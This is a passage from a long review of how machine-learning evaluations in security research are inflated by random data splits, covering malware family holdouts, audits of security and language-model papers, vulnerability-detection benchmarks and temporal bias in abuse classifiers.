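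*Beyond Labeling* (2019) compares AVClass's names with those from YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising particular malware. In a set of 1,196 files, each YARA family had an average of 4.2 different AVClass names. Some of these may be real subfamilies, and the boundaries between families aren't always clear. ClarAVy wrongly gave the name Zeus to 168 files in one of its test collections, but 133 of them came from families such as Citadel and Gameover Zeus, which are built on Zeus's source code. If a researcher trains a detector on Zeus and tests it on Citadel, Citadel counts as a new family even though it shares much of its code with Zeus. Scores from family splits are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

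### Why one variant can give away thousands of files

A few families account for a large share of the files in malware collections. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 3.2 million files with 6,787 identified malware families. Twelve of these account for 34% of the malicious files in its training and test sets, and the largest, berbew, has 174,481 files. A random split that used four-fifths of the files for training would put about 140,000 berbew files in the training set and 35,000 in the test set. If all the berbew files contained the same distinctive run of bytes, a detector that learned this pattern would classify all 35,000 test files correctly.

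The same random split also leaks information about small families. A test file from a family of n files has at least one relative in the training set with probability 1 − 0.2^(n − 1), which is 80% for a family of two, 96% for three and 99.8% for five.

Detectors do seem to use this kind of shortcut. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), Dambra, Han and colleagues trained a detector on the contents of program files and found that short byte sequences accounted for 51% of the total feature importance. They compare such features to signatures, which identify known samples precisely but don't work well on unknown ones.

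### Splits built to a chosen difficulty

When a detector already scores above 99%, an improvement is hard to see without millions of test files. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a way to make small test sets harder. They took 184 malware families, as named by AVClass, with 8,000 training files and 2,000 test files from each. For each family, they trained a separate copy of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on that family's training files and 8,000 harmless files. They tested every copy on all 184 families, which produced a matrix of 33,856 recall figures with a row for each training family and a column for each test family.

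The figures vary greatly. Training MalConv on some families gave it almost no ability to detect the others, and some families were hard to detect whichever family it had trained on. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and here used features designed by experts, produced a nearly identical matrix. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the families than on the type of detector.

MalConv's recall still differed greatly from one family to the next when more families were added to the training data. When it trained on the five families that had generalised best, it caught about 70% of the malware on average, and going from 5 to 35 of these families brought little improvement. When it trained on the ten that had generalised worst, it caught malware from those ten families and almost nothing else.

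Patel and colleagues used the MalConv matrix to search for splits of a given difficulty:

1. They set a target recall of 90% for an easy split, 50% for a medium one and 25% for a hard one.
2. They listed every pair of a training family and a test family whose recall was within five percentage points of the target.
3. They drew pairs from the list at random. They kept a pair only if its two families were also within five points of the target when matched with every family already chosen for the other side.
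4. They stopped when they had ten training families and ten test families. If the search got stuck, they widened the margin by five points and continued.

The researchers made ten splits at each difficulty level and ran four detectors on them. MalConv GCT extends MalConv, and the byte n-gram model uses short byte sequences.

| Detector | Normal test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
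| Byte n-grams | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
| MalConv GCT | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |

The search picked these families for their difficulty, so the drops are not typical losses. XGBoost lost about half a percentage point on the easy splits and 27 points on the hard ones, although all of them were proper family splits. A test on "unseen families" could therefore give either result, depending on which families are held out. Patel and colleagues don't report the loss for families held out at random, which would be a better guide to the typical loss.

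The drops may also be larger because each split trains on only ten families, while a security company would have thousands. The researchers say a random sample with the same number of files gives at least 90% in every case, so the number of files isn't the problem, but a random sample would include many more families.

Patel and colleagues call the table's figures accuracy, but some may be recall. Half of each test set is harmless, so a detector could get 50% accuracy by guessing, and MalConv GCT's 33.49% makes more sense as recall. If the normal column gives accuracy and the others give recall, the drops are only approximate.

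Still, the order of difficulty is convincing, because all four detectors did worse on the medium splits than on the easy ones, and worse again on the hard ones, even though the search used only MalConv's results.

### 670 training families and 1,500 new ones

Dambra and colleagues trained on far more families and didn't choose them for their difficulty. They collected Windows malware from VirusTotal's live feed on 82 days between August 2021 and March 2022. They trained on 100 files from each of 670 families, along with 16,611 harmless programs. They took the family names from AVClass2, the successor to AVClass. When they checked the names again 54 days after the collection ended, 9.7% of the files they had initially gathered had a different family name.

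They trained three detectors using random forests, another method based on decision trees. The first used static features, which come from a file's contents. The second used dynamic features, which record what a program does when it runs in a sandbox (an isolated test computer). The third used both.

They had two further sets of malware for testing. One has 18,000 files from 1,500 families that never reached 100 files. The other has 16,500 files that AVClass2 couldn't assign to any family. The results table calls its columns "Unseen" and "Singletons" without saying which set is which. "Unseen" almost certainly means the 1,500 small families, and "Singletons" the files without a family name, since that is AVClass's own term for them. Both sets contain only malware, so the accuracy figures for them are recall:

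| Features | Known families, cross-validation | 1,500 unseen families | Files with no family name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.967 | 0.815 | 0.943 |
| Dynamic | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.805 |
| Both | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.985 |

The cross-validation column is an average over 13 broad types of malware, such as worms and ransomware, so only differences of more than a point or two mean much. The static detector missed about 3% of the malware from known families and 18% from unseen ones, while the dynamic detector's results barely changed. A buyer relying on cross-validation would have preferred static features to dynamic ones, but the dynamic detector was eight points better on new families.

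A program's behaviour probably carries over to new families better than its code does, because different families have to do some of the same things, such as running again after the computer restarts. Their code can do this in many ways.

The unnamed files are weaker evidence about new families. A file can lack a family name because antivirus products gave it only generic labels, so many of these files may belong to families in the training data. That would explain why the static detector did nearly as well on them as in cross-validation.

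Another limitation is that all the unseen families are small. They may be harder to detect than other new families, or easier, since Dambra and colleagues kept only files that at least 20 antivirus engines had flagged. If AVClass2 split some large families, a few of the "unseen" families were in the training data under another name.

### Uneven families in the training data

The first version of the training data had 24 or 25 files from each of 670 families, 16,611 in total. Dambra and colleagues also built an uneven version with the same families, in which 29% of the families had a single file, 41% had two to five, and only a few had more than 30. They chose these proportions to match the MOTIF collection.

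| Features | F1 in cross-validation, even | F1 in cross-validation, uneven | Recall on unseen families, even | Recall on unseen families, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.815 | 0.653 |
| Dynamic | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.855 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.637 |

Cross-validation shows almost no difference between the two versions. But on unseen families, the static detector missed 35% of the malware instead of 18%, and the detector with both kinds of features missed 36% instead of 9%. The dynamic detector did about as well on unseen families, but its recall on files with no family name fell from 0.805 to 0.328.

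Dambra and colleagues attribute the drop to families with too few examples to learn from. They may be right, but the uneven version also had only 4,821 malicious files instead of 16,611, with the same number of harmless programs, so malware fell from half of the training data to 22%. That change by itself tends to make a detector flag fewer files. To isolate the effect of unevenness, the researchers would have needed an even version with 4,821 malicious files, or about seven per family.

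In a separate experiment, recall on unseen families rose as they added more training families. This is another reason to expect smaller losses in practice than on the ten-family splits of Patel and colleagues.

### Twelve later weeks and 75 new families

Researchers can use EMBER2024 to study new families that appeared naturally over time. It covers 64 weeks from September 2023 to December 2024, with 50,500 files a week, half of them malicious. The files are mostly Windows programs, with some Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. The detector caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

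They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores the share of malware in the test set. Their detector scored 0.9971 over the 12 weeks. The researchers conclude that their features resist concept drift over short periods. That is plausible, but they pooled the 12 weeks and gave no random-split score for comparison, so readers can't tell whether the detector was slightly better at the start.

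The score is also high partly because some of the test malware is familiar. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each week but not between weeks, so a test file can be a near-copy of a training file from an earlier week. A detector in use would meet such copies too, so including them doesn't inflate the score, but it makes the score a poor measure of performance on new families.

To test detection of unseen families, the researchers picked 75 families that had at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set. They mixed the 2,709 files from these families with the 303,000 harmless test files, and the precision-recall score was 0.8992.

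The fall from 0.9971 to 0.8992 looks like the cost of new families, and Joyce and colleagues read it that way. But malware made up half of the full test set and only 0.9% of this one. As the earlier calculation on the share of harmful items showed, that alone lowers precision. The published recall and false positive rate show how large this effect is:

| Test set | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | Precision |
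|---|---|---|---|
| 303,000 malicious, 303,000 harmless | 286,274 | 3,030 | 0.99 |
| 2,709 malicious, 303,000 harmless | 2,559 | 3,030 | 0.46 |

Both rows assume that the detector catches 94.48% of the malware, so the second row shows what would happen if new families were no harder to detect. Precision at this threshold would still drop by more than half. The overall score would drop less, because it also covers stricter thresholds with fewer false alarms, but some drop was inevitable. The two published scores can't show how much of the fall, if any, comes from the new families. A fair comparison would mix 2,709 randomly chosen malicious files from known families with the same harmless files and recalculate the score.

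Another result in the same study suggests that the new families weren't especially difficult. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first and mixed them with the harmless test files. Malware made up 2% of the total, which should have made a high precision-recall score easier to reach than with the new families, but the detector scored only 0.5722. Its ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, so these evasive files were harder to detect. The researchers don't give an ordinary AUC for the new families.

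The 2,709 files are also less than 1% of the malware in the test period, so missing all of them would have lowered the detector's overall recall by less than one percentage point. The true share of malware from new families is probably higher, because this count leaves out new families with fewer than ten files and all files with no family name. Unnamed files make up 16% of the malware in the training and test sets, and some may belong to new families that antivirus vendors had not yet named.

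### Tests that found little or no loss

Piskozub, De Gaspari and colleagues (2021), in *MalPhase*, detect malware from summaries of network connections, such as how long each one lasted and how much data it carried. They trained their detector on 38 families and tested it on six others. To make the test realistic, they mixed harmless connections in with the malicious ones. The F1 scores for known families are approximate:

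| Harmless connections per malicious one | Known families | Six new families |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 78% |
| 4 | 77% | 7 points lower |

The two scores were close again when there were eight harmless connections for each malicious one, but at that ratio the detector did badly on known families too, with an F1 of 56%.

This loss is small, but one of the six new families, virut, supplied 86% of their connections, so the result may mostly describe virut. The malicious traffic also came from malware run in sandboxes, while most of the harmless traffic came from two research servers. A detector that had learned to recognise sandbox traffic would do about equally well on known and new families, which is what the researchers found. They removed traffic that the sandboxes themselves had produced, which reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

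*Neurlux* (Jindal, Salls and colleagues, 2019) reports no loss. Neurlux is a neural network that reads sandbox reports as if they were ordinary text. The researchers trained it on data that excluded one malware family, then tested it on that family, and it detected all 346 files.

Neurlux detected all 346 files, but members of one family resemble each other, so the result is closer to a single success than to 346. If the files were independent, it would be strong evidence that Neurlux misses fewer than about 1% of such files. Patel and colleagues found that some families are easy to detect after training on others and some are nearly impossible, and a test on one family can't show which kind is more common. The test also has no false positive rate, so a detector that flagged everything would have passed it.

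The family may not even have been new to Neurlux. Jindal and colleagues used complete antivirus labels as family names, and this one was "Trojan.Viz.Gen.1". Their list counts "Win32.Virtob.Gen.12" and "Win32.Virtob.Gen.12.Dam" as separate families. Sebastián and colleagues also grouped files by complete labels, which split families badly. In one collection, the measure of how well each family's files stayed together was only 2.4%. Relatives of the 346 files could easily have remained in the training data under other labels.

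Neurlux's accuracy fell from 96.8% in cross-validation to 87.0% on a security company's collection. This is a source split, so new families may account for only part of the drop.

Like the dynamic detector of Dambra and colleagues, which lost only two points on unseen families, MalPhase and Neurlux look at what malware does rather than at its bytes. Together, the three make it more believable that behaviour carries over to new families, although neither MalPhase nor Neurlux would be enough to establish it.

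### New families and elapsed time

Dambra and colleagues provide the best evidence on new families without a large difference in dates, because their known and unseen families came from the same feed in the same months. The dates aren't perfectly matched, since about 38% of the training malware had first reached VirusTotal more than a year before they collected it, and they don't give the corresponding figure for the unseen families. But there was no systematic date gap like the one in a chronological split, so the 15-point loss with static features is probably due mostly to the families.

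That figure may be too low for future families. Malware from the same months can share tools and tricks even when its authors differ, and later families may have less in common with the training data.

A detector's score can also fall over time without any new families. Authors revise their malware, and a detector may fail on the latest version of a family it knows. Harmless software changes as well, which can alter the false positive rate. EMBER2024 suggests that these effects are small over 12 weeks, but that is weak evidence about their size over several years.

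How much new families matter overall depends on their share of the malware. As in the invented prompt example, overall recall is a weighted average of recall on familiar and new families. With the static detector's figures of 0.967 and 0.815, it works out as follows:

| Malware from new families | Overall recall | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, as in EMBER2024 | 0.966 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.921 | 4.6 |
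| 100% | 0.815 | 15.2 |

Even if every malicious file came from a new family, this Windows detector would miss about 18% of them. The best LAMDA detector missed 64% of the Android malware from 2018 to 2025. Android and Windows malware may differ too much to compare directly, but if the Windows results carry over, new families alone can't explain a miss rate that high unless later families are much harder to detect than the ones in this test. Changes within old families could explain some of the remaining misses. A chronological test could distinguish the two effects by reporting monthly recall separately for new families and for those in the training data, if the family labels were accurate enough to tell them apart.

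## How common are these mistakes in security research?

The malware studies described so far tested a handful of detectors, so they are weak evidence of how many published results have the same faults. Two groups have investigated this by reading a sample of papers and checking how the researchers tested their classifiers. One group reviewed machine learning in security generally, and the other reviewed security research that involves large language models.

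### Thirty papers from four conferences

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers for ten common mistakes, which it calls pitfalls. The researchers skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and picked ones that relied heavily on machine learning and covered a wide range of topics. Six of the 30 are about malware detection, and the others deal with subjects such as network intrusions, software vulnerabilities and abuse on social networks. The sample includes the papers that introduced DREBIN, MaMaDroid and TESSERACT. Because the researchers chose the papers by hand, the study's percentages are only a rough guide to the field.

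Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The reviewers marked a pitfall as "partly present" if the paper had dealt with some of its effect, and as not present if the paper had corrected the problem or narrowed its claims to allow for it. They decided doubtful cases in the paper's favour. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

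Every paper had at least three pitfalls, TESSERACT included. Three of the ten concern how researchers collect and split their data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) give the shares of papers fully affected in a shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*:

- Sampling bias means that the data doesn't represent what the classifier will meet in use. It was fully present in 60% of the papers and at least partly present in 90%.
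- Data snooping means training with information that nobody would have in practice. It was fully present in 57% and at least partly present in 73%.
- Spurious correlations let a classifier separate the classes by something unrelated to the task, such as which store an app came from. They were fully present in 20%.

Arp and colleagues give no separate figure for temporal snooping, which means ignoring dates. They count it as data snooping, along with using the test set before the final test and cleaning the data with information that wouldn't normally be available. They found clear data snooping in 22 papers (73%), so at most 22 had a clear case of temporal snooping, and possibly far fewer. Other papers may have had it too, because the reviewers marked data snooping as "unclear" when a paper didn't explain its split.

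The papers discussed only 22% of their pitfalls. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors and received replies from 49, who had worked on 13 of the papers. All 49 accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall. Of the respondents, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

### Four re-run experiments

Arp and colleagues then re-ran published methods from four areas of security to see how much such mistakes can matter. They did not measure the effect of ignoring dates in any of the four experiments, and instead refer to TESSERACT and earlier work for that.

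The Android experiment used 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. DREBIN's recall was 0.964 when the 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese stores, and 0.846 when they, like the harmless ones, came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because most of the apps were harmless. Google Play's web address was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless.

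VulDeePecker is a neural network that detects vulnerabilities in source code. Some buffer sizes in its dataset occurred almost entirely in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets. A simple linear classifier that used only short runs of symbols detected 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker detected 81.8% at the same false positive rate. VulDeePecker probably relied on similar surface clues.

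Another experiment tested two methods for identifying programmers by their coding style, using code from 204 entrants in a programming competition. Many entrants pasted a personal template into every answer, including code they never used. Removing the unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The original classifiers had therefore relied heavily on the templates, but the smaller drop is a better estimate of how much the templates had inflated the methods' scores.

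The last experiment compared Kitsune, a network intrusion detector built from neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The simulated attack was too conspicuous to show whether a complicated detector was worth having.

These are examples of what can go wrong, chosen from areas where the researchers had published. They don't give an average effect for the 30 papers.

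### Seventy-two papers on language models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) similarly audited research with language models. They searched eight security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024, screened more than 1,000 candidate papers, and kept the 72 in which a language model was essential to the work. Some of these papers use models for security tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, and others study the security or safety of the models themselves. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one.

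Their definition of data leakage covers training or fine-tuning a language model on data that wouldn't normally be available in practice, or on data that may contain test items. This includes more than bad splits. A researcher can split a dataset correctly by date and still have leakage if the company that built the model had already trained it on the test items.

Because companies rarely publish their training data, the reviewers often couldn't tell whether test data had leaked into it. They marked leakage as "present" when they had clear evidence that it affected the whole paper, and "likely present" when it was probable but they had no direct evidence. Leakage is typically "likely present" when a model was trained on web data and the test set was online before the model's training cutoff.

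| Data leakage | Papers | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 15 (20.8%) | 7 |
| Partly present | 5 (6.9%) | 2 |
| Likely present | 27 (37.5%) | 1 |

Together these make 47 papers, or 65%, although a later passage in the study gives 57%. More than half of the 47 are "likely" cases, so the 65% is better read as the share of papers at risk. The guidelines also allowed reviewers to mark leakage as "present" without proof when people in the field widely assume that a model trained on the data in question, as with Wikipedia. The reviewers agreed less about leakage than about most other pitfalls. Their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with an average of 0.55.

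One of the study's experiments shows why "likely" and "present" need to stay separate. PrimeVul is a dataset of vulnerabilities from well-known open-source projects, so language models could easily have trained on its contents. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. A model can learn from text without being able to recite it, so this result doesn't rule out leakage, but it is evidence against assuming that models have memorised everything public.

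In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on three vulnerability datasets. Adding 20% of the test items to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11. They present this as an illustration, not an estimate for the 72 papers.

They also compared research topics by the average share of the nine pitfalls that reviewers marked "present":

| Topic | Average share of pitfalls present |
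|---|---|
| Vulnerability repair | 27.78% |
| Vulnerability detection | 23.70% |
| Security of language models | 19.91% |
| Safety of generative AI | 19.84% |
| Secure code generation | 17.78% |
| Fuzzing (finding bugs with unusual inputs) | 15.28% |

The figure for safety research works out at about 1.8 pitfalls per paper, and doesn't mean that a fifth of safety papers have data leakage. Across all topics, the reviewers marked pitfalls as "present" 134 times. Only 15 of those marks were for leakage, while 53 were for failing to identify the exact version of a model, which makes a result hard to reproduce but doesn't necessarily inflate it.

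The papers discussed 15.71% of the pitfalls that reviewers rated as at least likely. The figure is low partly because it includes 62 cases of unidentified model versions, none of which were discussed. Without them, the share is about a fifth. The table shows that nearly half of the papers with clear leakage acknowledged it, but only one of the 27 with "likely" leakage did.

### Random and chronological splits in vulnerability detection

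Neither audit measured what a random split does to a score. Outside malware, some of the most direct measurements come from detectors that classify pieces of source code as vulnerable or safe. *VulEval* (2024) reports F1 for the same detectors on one collection of code, split first at random and then by the date of the patch:

| Detector | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 39.30 | 4.74 |
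| LineVul, fine-tuned | 40.41 | 4.82 |
| Average of seven fine-tuned models | 38.97 | 6.86 |
| Average of four rule-based tools | 7.85 | 10.61 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 12.03 | 14.22 |

The rule-based tools and ChatGPT serve as a control, because the researchers didn't train them on this collection. Their scores rose slightly on the later code, but should have fallen if that code were simply harder to classify. The fine-tuned models' drop in scores must therefore be related to what they learned from the training data.

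However, some of the 32-point drop is probably decay rather than inflation. The training patches date from before 21 March 2018 and the test patches from after 21 July 2022, so the detectors were more than four years out of date. Retraining would probably reduce this decay, as it did in the TESSERACT experiments.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported that up to 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in older datasets were exact copies of training items. It introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with duplicates removed, a split by date, and all functions from one commit kept in the same split. StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26 when trained and tested on the older BigVul dataset. The same trained model scored 3.09 on PrimeVul, and retraining it on PrimeVul raised that to 18.05.

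The labels changed along with the split, so the fall from 68 to 18 doesn't measure the effect of the split alone. In manual checks, only 25% of the functions that BigVul labels as vulnerable were vulnerable, compared with 86% to 92% for PrimeVul's two labelling methods. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, which tends to lower F1. *Two Views, One Fix* (2026) reports that PrimeVul's training and test sets contain different mixes of vulnerabilities. For example, out-of-bounds writes make up less than 7% of the training set and more than 16% of the test set. A drop caused by this difference isn't evidence of leakage.

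Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, split a single collection of about 30,600 Java methods in several ways. Their chronological split trains on vulnerabilities published before 2023 and tests on those from July 2023 onwards. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Random split | Unseen projects | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
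| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

UniXcoder's score fell by 0.275 on later vulnerabilities, while DeepSeek-Coder lost almost nothing on them but did very badly on unseen projects. CodeBERT scored zero because it flagged nothing at the default threshold. A lower threshold would have given it a usable score, since its area under the precision-recall curve on unseen projects was 0.347, practically the same as UniXcoder's 0.346. Near-duplicates don't seem to explain the losses, because removing them left the random split effectively unchanged.

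### Why a count of flaws can't give the size of the error

If a paper had tested the four Java models on the random split, auditors would record the same flaw for all four, although correcting it lowers one model's score by 0.006 and another's by 0.422. Arp and colleagues' 57% figure for data snooping therefore can't be used to estimate how far security papers overstate their results. That would require re-running the experiments.

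The effect also depends on which split a researcher corrects. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes tests of network intrusion detectors in which splitting by time made little difference, but splitting by attack type revealed a very large weakness. When the later part of each attack type went into the test set, detection fell from 100% under a random split to 99.5% for a random forest, and from 99.9% to 96.2% for a neural network. False positive rates rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. When the researchers instead kept one attack type out of training at a time, the random forest caught only 76.2% of it on average, and the neural network only 25.8%.

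### Has practice improved since 2019?

The available datasets have clearly improved since TESSERACT appeared at a leading security conference in 2019, but there is little sign that typical practice has. Nobody seems to have repeated an audit with the same criteria on newer papers. The 73% for data snooping and the 65% for data leakage don't show a trend, because the two studies used different definitions and looked at different kinds of research.

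Narrower reviews suggest that random splits are still common. In vulnerability detection, *Direction for Detection* (2024) found that researchers mostly split data at random and rarely by date. Researchers say they do this partly to compare their scores with earlier work, so even those who know the faults of random splits may keep using them. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) concludes that studies define labels, splits and success too differently for readers to compare scores directly between papers.

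Intrusion detection has similar problems. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) criticises random splits and using test data to choose a model or set its alarm threshold. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) covers industrial control systems, where consecutive sensor readings are often almost identical, so shuffling is especially risky. It warns that a chronological split can leak too, for example if researchers rescale the data using averages from the whole dataset.

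Researchers now have less excuse for not testing by date. PrimeVul and JavaVulBench come with chronological splits, and LAMDA and EMBER2024 provide dated malware. But labels need dates too. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) points out that code everyone considers safe may later turn out to be vulnerable. Training on old code with today's labels gives the detector knowledge that nobody had at the time. The paper proposes training on the labels known at a given date and testing against those available one period later.

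## Do hate-speech and abuse classifiers do worse on later posts and other sources?

Some classifiers do much worse and others barely change. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained classifiers on five collections of social media posts and split each collection both at random and by date. Their fine-tuned language models scored 0.5 to 17 points lower on the chronological split than on the random one. The largest drop was on a dataset long used as a standard test, and a few prolific posters may explain as much of that drop as the passage of time does.

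### Five datasets in four languages

Two of the datasets are in English. For the first, Waseem and Hovy (*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, 2016) searched Twitter for 17 terms that often appear near racism or sexism, and labelled 16,914 tweets. The second, named after its lead author, Founta, covers ten days of tweets. The others are Chinese comments labelled as sexist or not, Spanish tweets, and Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma.

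Jin and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last 15%. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a small language model (RoBERTa for English, BERT for the rest) and also trained a simple classifier on word counts. The scores are macro F1 out of 100, the average of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for other posts.

| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Change | Change for the word-count rule |
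|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Waseem) | 33 months | 83.26 | 66.33 | −16.93 | −16.03 |
| English (Founta) | 10 days | 88.49 | 87.99 | −0.50 | +1.26 |
| Italian | 26 months | 74.85 | 65.13 | −9.72 | −3.65 |
| Spanish | 10 months | 73.44 | 72.67 | −0.77 | +1.19 |
| Chinese | 8 years | 77.52 | 76.81 | −0.71 | −4.52 |

Classifiers mostly lose more performance on datasets that cover a longer period, but BERT lost almost none on the Chinese data, which covers eight years. The Founta data covers only ten days, in which little can change, so its result isn't evidence that abuse classifiers keep performing well on later posts.

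On the Waseem data, the drop in performance comes from missed abuse. Jin and colleagues break down the results for a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 English hate-speech and toxicity datasets. It caught 84.0% of the abusive tweets in the random test set and 40.2% in the chronological one, while the share of other tweets it wrongly flagged fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. The Android detectors in LAMDA also had more misses and fewer false alarms. The further-trained RoBERTa's macro F1 fell by 12.93 points, less than plain RoBERTa's. Training on related data may therefore help, but if the 11 datasets included Waseem and Hovy's, the model had already seen some of the test tweets.

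The Italian result is less certain than it looks because the test set contains few hateful tweets. The published scores imply that about 78 of the 506 tweets are hateful, so the fall in recall from 50.4% to 31.4% amounts to about 15 tweets. The change on the Chinese data was tiny because a rise in recall on sexist comments, from 64.2% to 74.8%, roughly cancelled out a fall in precision, from 74.6% to 66.2%.

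Each classifier was already somewhat out of date when its test began, because the posts used to decide when to stop training came between the training and test posts. This caused some of these losses, and retraining might recover part of them. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on Italian tweets about immigrants that compared training on a moving window of recent tweets with training on a growing collection. Adding tweets from closer to the test date helped a lot, but simply adding more tweets did not.

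### A cooking show in the test set

One of Waseem and Hovy's search terms was "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, because viewers often posted sexist tweets about its female contestants. Jin and colleagues found that the show became a topic in the data only in 2015, and the chronological test set starts in March 2015. The words most strongly associated with abuse are "sexist", "women" and "islam" in the training tweets, and "kat", "#mkr" and "andre" in the test tweets. A classifier trained on tweets without the contestants' names tended to miss tweets attacking them, unless the tweet also contained a gendered word such as "girls".

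A random split puts tweets about the show in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can learn that "kat" goes with abuse. Jin and colleagues removed names, hashtags and other topic words that had drawn the model's attention, then retrained it. The random-split score fell from 87.64 to 84.95, while the chronological score rose slightly, from 74.71 to 75.03. The topic words had therefore inflated the random-split score by nearly three points without helping on later tweets. But about three-quarters of the gap between the two scores remained, and removing more words barely reduced it further.

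The Chinese dataset came from searches for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and no single event dominates its later comments. Jin and colleagues conclude that general search terms make a dataset less sensitive to time. That is plausible, but the Italian dataset also came from neutral search terms, and BERT still lost 9.72 points on it. The overlap in vocabulary between training and test sets doesn't predict the losses well either. Moving to a chronological split reduced the overlap more for the Chinese data (from 0.243 to 0.211, where 1 means identical vocabularies) than for the Italian data (from 0.190 to 0.173). The five datasets differ in language, platform, size and subject, so nobody can isolate one cause.

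### Were the later tweets just harder?

As a control, Jin and colleagues asked OpenAssistant, a chat model with 30 billion parameters, whether each English post was abusive, without training it on either dataset. On the Waseem data, it scored 64.26 on the random test set and 71.48 on the chronological one. On the Founta data, the scores were 70.54 and 70.77.

The later Waseem tweets are therefore not harder for every model. They may be easier to recognise as abuse, since 8.4% of them contain a swear word, against 5.6% in the random test set. The fine-tuned models' losses must have to do with what they learned from the older tweets. I wouldn't add the 7 points to the 17 to get a true loss of 24, because OpenAssistant was doing a slightly different task. Waseem and Hovy labelled only racism and sexism, so other kinds of abuse count as harmless in their data. Swearing may also help a prompted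 model more than it helps one that has learned the dataset's quirks.

### Sorting the two classes separately

For their chronological split, Jin and colleagues sorted the abusive posts and the other posts by date separately, then took the oldest 70% of each for training and the newest 15% of each for testing. This keeps the share of abusive posts the same in both sets, so a changing mix can't distort the scores. But the two classes can come from different periods, which breaks TESSERACT's rule about matching dates.

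In a hypothetical extreme case, all the abusive posts date from 2014 and all the harmless ones from 2015, spread evenly over each year. The test set would contain abusive posts from November and December 2014, while the training set would contain harmless posts from as late as September 2015. Some training posts would be ten months newer than some test posts, so the split wouldn't really be chronological.

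The real datasets are surely less extreme, but the Waseem data may have a problem. Among the test tweets, the correlation between abuse and the word "kat" is 0.55, which is very high for a single word. Perhaps the annotators labelled most tweets about Kat as sexist, or perhaps the harmless test tweets come from weeks when few people were discussing the show. Mismatched dates raised scores in one version of the TESSERACT experiment and lowered them in another, so we can't tell which way they would push scores here. Sorting all the posts together would avoid the problem.

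### A few people wrote most of the hateful tweets

Another fault of the Waseem data is that a few users wrote most of its hateful tweets. Waseem and Hovy reported that nine users sent the 1,972 racist tweets, but not how the tweets were divided among them. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users wrote 65% of all the hateful tweets. The figures differ partly because researchers have to download the tweets themselves and some disappear. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, could still download 16,172 of the dataset's tweets in May 2017, while Arango and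 colleagues got 14,949 in late 2018.

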